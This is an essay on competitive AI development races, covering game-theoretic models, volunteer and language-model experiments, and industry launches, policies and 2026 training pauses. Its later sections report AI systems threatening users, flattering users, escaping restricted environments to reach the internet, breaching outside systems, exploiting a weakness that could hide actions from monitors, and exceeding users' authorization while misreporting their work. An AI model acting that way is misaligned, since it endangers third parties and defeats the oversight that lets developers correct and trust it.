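In the models so far, each developer decides once how careful to be. But AI companies decide again with each new AI system, and they can see at least some of what their rivals do. A company that slows down can speed up again if nobody follows, and a company that speeds up may find its rival doing the same. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI development to go no faster than safety work. The obvious obstacle was that a company that slowed down might fall behind. In models of repeated decisions, this need not happen, because companies that care only about profit can restrain each other if the danger is large enough and each soon notices what the other is doing.

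### A race in which firms choose their speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, where speed 0 is a pause and speed 1 is racing. A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. Safety research and public institutions advance at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, and their progress sets a safety threshold. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits occurs at hazard rate λ. The danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the models that already exist.

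Each firm's profit at any moment is

exp(α*A* − β*B*)

where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains 0.1 units of capability earns 22 per cent more if its rival stands still, and 11 per cent more if its rival gains just as much.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. They can race forever at speed 1, or they can pace, which means that both move at speed *g* and stay on the threshold without any risk. An income that starts at 1, grows at a steady rate and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1 ÷ (*r* − growth rate) today, and a constant hazard works like extra discounting. Relative to a firm's starting profit, the two courses are therefore worth

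pacing: 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses these values of α and β with *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The hazard in their example grows as the frontier moves further from the threshold, but a constant hazard λ makes the arithmetic easier. Pacing is then worth 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1 ÷ (2 + λ).

| Hazard rate λ | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
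|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Only racing |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Only pacing |

The last column changes at hazard rates of 0.5 and 1. Slowing from speed 1 to speed 0.5 lowers the growth of a firm's profit by (1 − *g*)α, which is 1. If its rival also slows down, the firm regains (1 − *g*)β, or 0.5, because the rival then reduces the firm's profit more slowly. Slowing down therefore costs the firm 1 if it does so alone and 0.5 if both do. It is worthwhile when the hazard it removes is greater than this cost.

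At a hazard of 0.3, either firm can secure 0.43 by racing, whatever its rival does, so neither will accept the 0.40 it would get from pacing. Both firms are better off racing than pacing, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma and neither wants an agreement to slow down. The people a disaster would harm may still want one. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their profits in a disaster, and firms that also took other people's losses into account would start pacing at a lower hazard.

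At 0.7 the game resembles a stag hunt. Both firms would rather pace, and they will keep pacing if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it does. This threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. A firm that starts racing ends up with 0.37, since its rival sees this at once and follows. But if both firms are already racing, neither can end the race by slowing down alone.

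In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a company that releases early takes the whole market before its rival can react. Perfect visibility removes that advantage. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for a wide range of profit functions, two firms can keep pacing forever if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each as racing. The proof requires that the hazard never be so high that racing stops being a believable threat.

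If the danger is equivalent to a constant hazard above 1, a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if it knew that its rival never would. The leader sets the frontier, so it can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up. A firm that is level with its rival cannot do this, because the rival's models will move the frontier forward anyway. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader has a capability of 0.2, exactly at the threshold, and its rival has 0.1. The danger is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, just below the cutoff. If the rival never slows down, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 from racing straight away, so it races by a narrow margin.

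### How dangerous the race has to be

The hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile equals the growth in profit that both firms give up by pacing, so it depends on how fast the industry is growing. If profits double every year when both firms race, and half that speed is safe, profits grow by 41 per cent a year when both pace. The firms then prefer to pace only if racing carries more than about a 29 per cent chance of disaster a year. In a slower market, where profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race, a 5 per cent chance is enough.

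AI companies' revenue has been growing faster than in either example, so under this model they seem less likely to slow down out of self-interest. The model probably overstates the problem, though, because it assumes that profits grow at the same rate forever. A company that expects its growth to level off soon has less to gain from racing.

When safety progresses faster, firms give up less by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. But faster safety progress may not end a race that is already an equilibrium. When the hazard starts at zero and rises with the frontier's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, because that distance then grows slowly and the hazard stays low for a long time.

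Pacing also has to begin early. If the firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they face the hazard while their profits don't grow. At λ = 0.7, two equally capable firms that are more than about 0.035 units of capability above the threshold do better to keep racing forever, and they can get that far above it in 0.07 time units of racing. Even at λ = 1.5, racing forever becomes the better choice after about 0.23 time units. So in the model, firms that would have paced from the start may refuse to pause later, even though the hazard is the same.

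### Hidden models and the time it takes to notice

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn of a new model for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only at deployment, which is also when the capability starts to earn money and create risk.

Suppose one firm secretly starts to race while the other continues to pace. After a time *L* the second firm finds out and races too, but by then the first has built up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it never loses. At λ = 0.7, breaking away is worth

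(1 − exp(−2.2*L*)) ÷ 2.2 + exp(−2.2*L*) ÷ 2.7

The first part is profit earned before the rival finds out, and the second is profit after that. With no lag, the total is 0.37, less than the 0.40 from pacing. The total reaches 0.40 when the lag *L* is about 0.20 time units and 0.43 when *L* is 0.5, so firms keep pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 0.20. This limit depends heavily on the hazard.

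| Hazard rate λ | Longest lag at which pacing survives (time units) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A time unit is the time a firm needs at full speed to add one unit of capability, so it has no fixed length in months. If both firms race, profits grow 2.7-fold in one unit. If such a race would double profits every year, a unit is about 17 months, and 0.20 units is about three and a half months. But *r* = 3 would then mean that the firms discount future profits at more than 200 per cent a year, which is far too impatient. More patient firms care more about the damage a race does later, so with *r* = 1.2, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.65 units, or about 11 months. Nobody has measured α, β or λ for the AI industry, so the example is evidence only that a lag of a few months can matter.

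Companies that want to pace can therefore gain by letting others see their internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company, such as staff from the testing organization METR, could shorten the lag or remove it. Transparency won't help when the hazard is below 0.5, because firms then prefer to race and have no use for checking on each other.

### When firms doubt that a rival will ever stop

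Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined a starker choice in *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never start again. Only pushing the frontier forward is dangerous, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped. They keep earning from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends in time to avoid the worst outcome. Beyond a certain point, a firm whose rival has just stopped would also want to stop. A firm that reaches this point knows that stopping will end the race, so it has no reason to go on. Competition can still carry the technology further than one firm would take it alone. In one example, firms compete for market share, and the hazard rises as the technology advances. A firm whose rival never got started would stop when the hazard reached 0.43, but two evenly matched firms may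 continue until it reaches 0.80.

Problems arise when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped and each suspects that its rival may never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm that never stops "crazy" and other firms rational. In their numerical example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.74.

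If both firms are known to be rational, a firm needs little transparency to stop first. It would do so even if its rival took almost 15 time units on average to notice that it had stopped. The chance that the rival notices before a disaster is then only about 1 in 16, but the gain from ending the race is large enough to justify the risk.

If each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these expected values.

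| Average time to notice a stop | Stop at once, as a rational rival also does | Race on until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When a firm takes 4 time units to notice that its rival has stopped, rational firms can agree to stop at once. Either could keep racing until it had proof that the other had kept its word, but waiting that long is too dangerous. Racing forever is also an equilibrium. When noticing takes 1 unit, waiting for proof is worth 1.65 and stopping at once is worth 1.51, so both firms would wait and the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so the race continues until the disaster. When noticing takes 0.25 units, stopping first is worth more than racing, and a rational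 rival will soon see the stop and follow.

Shortening the detection lag therefore does harm at first, but helps once the lag is short enough. In this example, the agreement to stop at once breaks down when the average lag falls below about 2.3 time units, and stopping first becomes worthwhile at about 0.56. I don't think this is a reason to keep AI companies from knowing what the others are doing, because a lag of 2.3 units is more than twice as long as the firms could expect to survive. Companies that would notice a halt within a small fraction of that time are already in the range where more transparency helps.

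Distrust is harder to fix, because if a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 5 per cent, no speed of detection will stop the race. If two rational firms each put that chance at 8 per cent, the probability that they race forever can be as high as 30 per cent, even if each sees instantly when the other stops. If they put it at 50 per cent, that upper limit falls to about 0.25 per cent.

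Models that already exist may also carry a permanent risk that stopping doesn't remove. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh find that only the increase in risk restrains a firm. It stops when the growth in profit from advancing falls below the rate at which the hazard is rising, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the present hazard. For a given rise in hazard, a higher present hazard makes the firm more willing to continue, because a firm that expects to be ruined soon anyway has little to lose. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is rising by 0.1 per time unit. If the present hazard is 0.1, the firm stops when advancing adds less than 50 per cent to its profit per time unit. If the present hazard is 0.4, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

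### Waiting for someone else to go first

Rivalry can also make firms move more slowly than is good for them. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can deploy a new technology now or test it for one period first. Nobody knows at the start whether it is safe. Deployment reveals this, and a firm whose product proves unsafe can withdraw it after one period of damage. AI companies build their systems in similar ways, so each firm can also learn about its own product from what happens to the other's. The first firm to deploy keeps more than half of the market later.

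In an invented example, the technology has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. A safe product earns 1 per period, which the firms share, and a firm that deploys one period before its rival keeps 60 per cent of the market. The two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The table shows each firm's expected payoff over two periods.

| | Both deploy now | Deploy first | Follow later | Both wait |
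|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests, damages of 2.5 if unsafe | 0.325 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Useless tests, damages of 4 if unsafe | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.28 | 0 |

With perfect tests, the firms would do best if both waited. But each firm does better by deploying now, whatever the other does (0.37 against 0.35 if the other waits, and 0.325 against 0.28 if it deploys), so both deploy too early. With useless tests, the only way to find out whether the product is safe is to sell it. A firm with no rival would do so, losing 0.5 on average in the first period and earning 0.7 in the second. Two rival firms face another prisoner's dilemma, in which waiting is the selfish choice. Each prefers to let the other take the risk, so neither deploys and both earn nothing.

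Choi and colleagues find that competition causes premature deployment when the technology is less likely to be unsafe, and too little deployment when the risk is higher. When the risk is higher still, firms would not deploy in the first period even if they acted together. Premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar, because a firm gains most from going first when its rival would otherwise have had a safe product too.

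"Too little" here means less than would maximize the firms' joint profit. When a disaster would greatly harm society, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best for everyone if neither firm deploys in the first period, so the firms' reluctance may protect the public. Their analysis also assumes that a firm expects to lose money in the first period because it would have to pay heavily for an accident. Firms that expect to pay for little of the damage would deploy at once, with or without a rival. AI developers today seem closer to that position, so excessive waiting is unlikely to be a problem for now.

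### When shared ruin drops out of the decision

The bleakest of these papers is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which concludes, as mentioned earlier, that the size of a disaster does not deter a race to AGI. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player, and π the probability that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

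leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both, so leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

Suppose π = 0.8 and *I* = 10. Leading is better than following once AGI is worth more than 12.5. If a disaster costs 500, deploying has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 137.5. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss. If the disaster costs 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower limit doesn't change, so the region grows with the cost of the disaster.

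The result depends on the assumption, built into the follower's payoff, that if a player holds back, its rival deploys an equally unsafe system at that moment. The player therefore never compares deploying with a situation in which nobody has deployed yet.

If we add that option, the size of the disaster matters again. Suppose AGI is worth 100 and the disaster causes a loss of 500. Leading is then worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, following is worth −100, and a world without AGI is worth 0. A player that could deploy first does better by waiting if it thinks its rival is more than 70 per cent likely to wait too. If the loss is 1,000, leading is worth −130 and following −200, and the threshold falls to 35 per cent. A larger disaster therefore makes restraint easier, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

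The risk of disaster can affect a player's decision even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually, because in the paper, safety research makes AGI safer the longer a player waits. Suppose one more period of research would lower the chance of a disaster from 20 to 12 per cent. If a disaster is worth −1,000, deploying now is worth −130 and letting the rival win one period later is worth −120, so the player would rather lose.

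The paper justifies its assumption on the grounds that the race is already under way, so the opponent will accelerate by default, whatever the player does. That could be true in the last days of a race, if a rival is about to deploy regardless and second place is worthless. The same logic appears in Fudenberg and Koh's model when two firms are level and one of them will never slow down. The assumption is not a very plausible description of the AI industry in general, because companies release one model after another, earn billions from second place and have time to respond to each other.

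Another result in the paper, which is harder to dismiss, concerns a player that believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts those probabilities at 0.8 and 0.7, the disaster no longer cancels out. The player then has an additional reason to lead, worth 0.1 × *D*, where *D* is the loss from a disaster, or 50 if *D* is 500. This is the paper's "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people who worry most about AGI can be the most eager to build it first. Both players can believe that their own system is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

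### What the models leave out

These models mostly involve two firms, and the AI industry has more. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their argument about visible stops works for any number of firms, as long as each sees the others' actions immediately and all are known to be rational. Both conditions are harder to meet with more firms. If a company faces five rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is only 59 per cent. The danger remains if even one firm continues, because the most capable firm sets the frontier.

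In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, safety progress is also free, and the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. In reality, AI companies carry out much of the safety research themselves. Suppose a firm could raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 by paying for more safety research and publishing the results. Pacing would then be worth 0.417 to each firm instead of 0.40. Each firm would pay at most 0.017 for the research, although together they would gain 0.034. Each would prefer the other to pay, so the threshold may rise more slowly than both would like, which would make pacing worth less.

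Finally, the model assumes that the firms agree about the hazard. Suppose instead that firm A puts it at 0.7 and firm B at 0.3, and that the two are level at the threshold. B expects a payoff of 0.43 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so it races. A would rather pace, but it cannot lower the danger by slowing down alone, so it races too and expects 0.37. The less worried firm sets the speed for both, much as the least careful player does in Polborn's one-shot model. If new evidence raised B's estimate above 0.5, pacing would become possible without any change in the law or in either firm's earnings.

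## How people and companies behave under competitive pressure

The firms in these models choose whatever benefits them most, but real managers may not. The argument's fourth premise, that a company that holds back alone loses out to its rivals, matters for safety only if the people who run AI companies respond to that loss, or to the fear of it, by taking less care. Researchers have tested for this response in simulated companies, paid volunteers and language models. There is also evidence from real AI developers, in their launches, policies and pauses, but it is harder to interpret.

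### A race between simulated companies

The experiments with volunteers and language models use a game adapted from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two companies must complete a number of development steps to win a prize worth 10,000. At each step, a company can pay 1 for safety precautions or skip them and move one and a half times as fast. The companies also share sales worth 4 at each step, and the faster one gets more. A company that always skips precautions risks a setback that wipes out all its gains, and skipping them half the time halves that risk.

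If the prize is 100 steps away, it is worth 100 per step, so sales hardly matter. Excluding sales, a company can then expect to earn the following amounts per step.

| Chance of a setback for a company that always skips precautions | Both careful | Careless against a careful rival | Both careless | Careful against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
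| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |

If skipping precautions carries a 20 per cent risk of losing the prize, both companies do best by skipping them, because they finish sooner and usually keep the prize. At 60 per cent they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by skipping precautions whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither skipped them. At 90 per cent the game is a stag hunt, in which each company does best by taking precautions only if the other does too.

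Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is earning more, and calculated which strategy becomes most common. If skipping precautions multiplies a company's speed by *s*, two careful companies earn more than two careless ones when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent when *s* is 1.5. But careful strategies become the most common only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent for the same *s*. Between those levels, a rule that enforced precautions would make the companies themselves better off.

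If the prize is a million steps away, it is worth only 0.01 per step, and the companies compete mainly for sales. One strategy in the model starts carefully and then copies the rival's last move. A careless company gains almost nothing against this strategy, because its head start is only one step in a million. Careful strategies then become common, even at some levels of risk where the companies would earn more by being careless. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should discourage risk-taking in some short races and encourage it in some long ones.

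Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the players' average earnings, and when they let a setback spread, it reaches only the other players. So the advice about long races doesn't apply to dangers that fall mostly on the public. The finding about short races is more relevant to AI companies, at least if their executives believe a decisive breakthrough is a few years away.

In the short race, adding competitors widens the range of risks at which companies need a rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who skips precautions and wins. In the original version of the race, all players compete with one another. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less careless behaviour when a few players competed with many others and most competed with only a few. Nearly all the leading AI developers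 compete with one another, so the original version probably describes them better.

### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of this game for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 finished. Each player acted as a company against one anonymous rival, and could see the rival's moves and progress after every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

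In each round, players who both chose the safe option got 1 point each, and players who both chose the unsafe option got 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Losers kept their points.

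The table gives the points a player could expect from a race of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Always unsafe, rival always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe in one round, rival always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 99 |

A player who plays a single unsafe round against a safe rival breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, while adding at most 10 percentage points of risk. At every maximum, a player gains by being slightly less careful than the rival, much like in the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues.

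This may explain why the study's main prediction failed. The prediction, which Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. But from the second round on, volunteers made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time in both versions. A second hypothesis, that people's general willingness to gamble would affect how they played, also failed.

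When the maximum personal risk was 10 per cent, the unsafe share was 64 per cent. The researchers added this version after seeing the first results, and it had a different mix of players. About 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the version with a 60 per cent maximum. The difference in unsafe shares between the two versions is barely significant in a simple comparison and disappears once the analysis controls for nationality and other traits, so the experiment offers little evidence that a higher personal risk made people more careful.

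The rival's behaviour seems to have mattered more. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. For someone who would otherwise choose either option equally often, that is the difference between a 50 and a 70 per cent chance of choosing the unsafe one. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. In the type of analysis they had planned, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the estimate is less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level (*p* = 0.057).

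The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe. This effect is barely significant if the analysis controls for each player's first move (*p* = 0.048), and not significant if it doesn't (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. If position is assumed to have the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

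AI executives differ from these volunteers in obvious ways. They have billions of dollars at stake instead of £2, they answer to boards and regulators, and they can talk to their rivals. They also make their decisions over years, while the whole experiment took about 20 minutes. A setback in the game harmed only the winner, so the volunteers never had to weigh their own gain against harm to outsiders.

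A more basic limitation is that every volunteer had a rival. Unsafe choices also earned more points per round, and some people would probably have made them just for the points. Without a comparison group that developed the technology with no rival, the experiment can't show how much of the 56 per cent was due to competition. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several older contest experiments that offer limited evidence of its effect. People in them took greater risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the prize.

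The experiment is weak evidence for one part of the argument, that people who see a rival cut corners may well do the same, even if the risk to themselves is large.

### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models as the players. The table shows the average share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
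|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human volunteers | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Even models with similar averages behaved differently. The rival's last move best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. People also varied more. The researchers sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns of play, and people's games included all eleven, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

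In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when it was in the lead and 33 per cent when it was last, a pattern that resembles the fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and the model made unsafe choices 63 per cent of the time when it was in the lead and 50 per cent when it was last.

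Pham and colleagues also tested whether a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. Telling it the immediate consequences of each move raised its share of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 per cent, although the rules had not changed. A model's choices in such a game may therefore depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the incentives, and they are not a substitute for evidence about people.

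### Launches and shortened tests

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is probably the best-known case of a hasty AI launch. Microsoft announced it on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced a rival, Bard. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance", referring to Google. Within days the chatbot was threatening users, and in a long conversation with a New York Times columnist it urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting conversations to five exchanges.

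Microsoft had some warning, because users in India had complained about the behaviour of an early version it tried there in late 2022. In 2024 the company confirmed to The New York Times, after first denying it, that this trial had included an early form of GPT-4 and that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed the trial beforehand. The early launch gained Microsoft little in search. StatCounter, which measures web traffic, put Bing's share of searches at 3.4 per cent at the end of 2023, less than one percentage point higher than before the launch. Managers rushed because they hoped for a much larger advantage than they got.

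OpenAI released its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), OpenAI squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and invited staff to a launch party before they had begun the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

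In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had only days to examine a new model. They had been given six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and one tester said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

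Both explanations may be true. A computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks, so days of testing in 2025 could cover more than days in 2023. But automated tests mostly check for dangers somebody has already thought of. If some problems appear only after people have tried things out for two months, a faster test suite will probably miss them.

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the release. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The model did well on the standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers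 felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention a competitor, and a company with no rivals might have made the same mistake, since it would also want to please its users. The case is better evidence for the second premise, that a cautious developer gives up something customers want, than for the fourth. It also shows how fast a company can respond when a fault is visible to everyone, but a model that helped a few users plan an attack would not produce thousands of public complaints over a weekend.

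These cases became public because a product misbehaved or employees spoke to journalists. The public rarely hears about a rushed test that happened to find every problem, or a launch that managers quietly postponed. The cases therefore show that companies sometimes hurry when a rival is about to act, but not how often they do.

### What company policies say about rivals

Company policies are better evidence than anecdotes in one respect, because companies write them in advance and publish them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk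 of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This resembles the strategy in Han and colleagues' game of starting carefully and then copying one's rival. The threat of being copied can discourage a rival from cutting corners, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But the clause also lets a company reason like the players in Polborn's model and argue that relaxing its own rules after a careless rival's release adds little to the overall risk. If several companies adopted such a clause, the least careful developer would influence all of their safeguards.

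Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous abilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Making a pause depend on a lead fits the models of a single race, in which a leader can be careful without losing only when the runner-up is far behind. In practice, it may mean that nobody pauses, because if the top-ranked model keeps its place for only about seven weeks, as Epoch AI found, no company is likely to think its lead is large enough. Anthropic's change is perhaps the clearest sign that the fourth premise describes how developers see their own position, since Anthropic had publicly promised to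 hold back alone and then decided that it could not. The change is weaker evidence about how much holding back would actually harm a company, because a company that wants to continue for other reasons can also point to its rivals.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies held back some of their work.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | What happened next |
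|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Started again on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks' pause for the environments |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
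| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead on 17 November |

OpenAI first stopped some work on its unreleased Astra model on 7 August, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI agents and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for going further. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the pause as fulfilling a commitment to step in when capabilities began to outpace safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

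Anthropic described its own measures in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It paused training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since told Axios that it also delayed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

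OpenAI's restraint included tighter security for its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this caused significant expense and delay, and that in mid-August a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to safer systems. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers, twice the performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. At the time, however, the monitoring covered training, tests and a model not yet on sale, so it could not directly drive away customers.

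The pause in September followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws before resuming training on 1 October.

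It is harder to tell whether the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had found several other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

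The two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total. If prices for a given level of capability fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a model that reached the market 25 days late would sell for about 10 to 15 per cent less. This is probably an upper limit on the loss, because smaller training runs and other research continued during at least part of that time. The pauses were much shorter than the two or more months of testing that critics of the industry often have in mind.

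OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It held the model back because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorized and at telling them what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached customers two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have.

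By late November neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models for professional use on 17 November and a ChatGPT version of one of them on the 23rd. But according to Exame, employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control and that some might never reach the public. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the laboratory and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Keeping a model in the laboratory would slow development less than stopping training, since the company could still use the model for research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk.

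### Concern for others or costs to the firm

A company that cared only about its profits could have done much of this. OpenAI's agents had broken out of its systems, which made them a security problem for the company as well as a danger to others. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or complain to a regulator. GPT-6.1's faults would have annoyed paying customers, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and reports its work badly. Companies ordinarily withhold a faulty product until a better one is ready.

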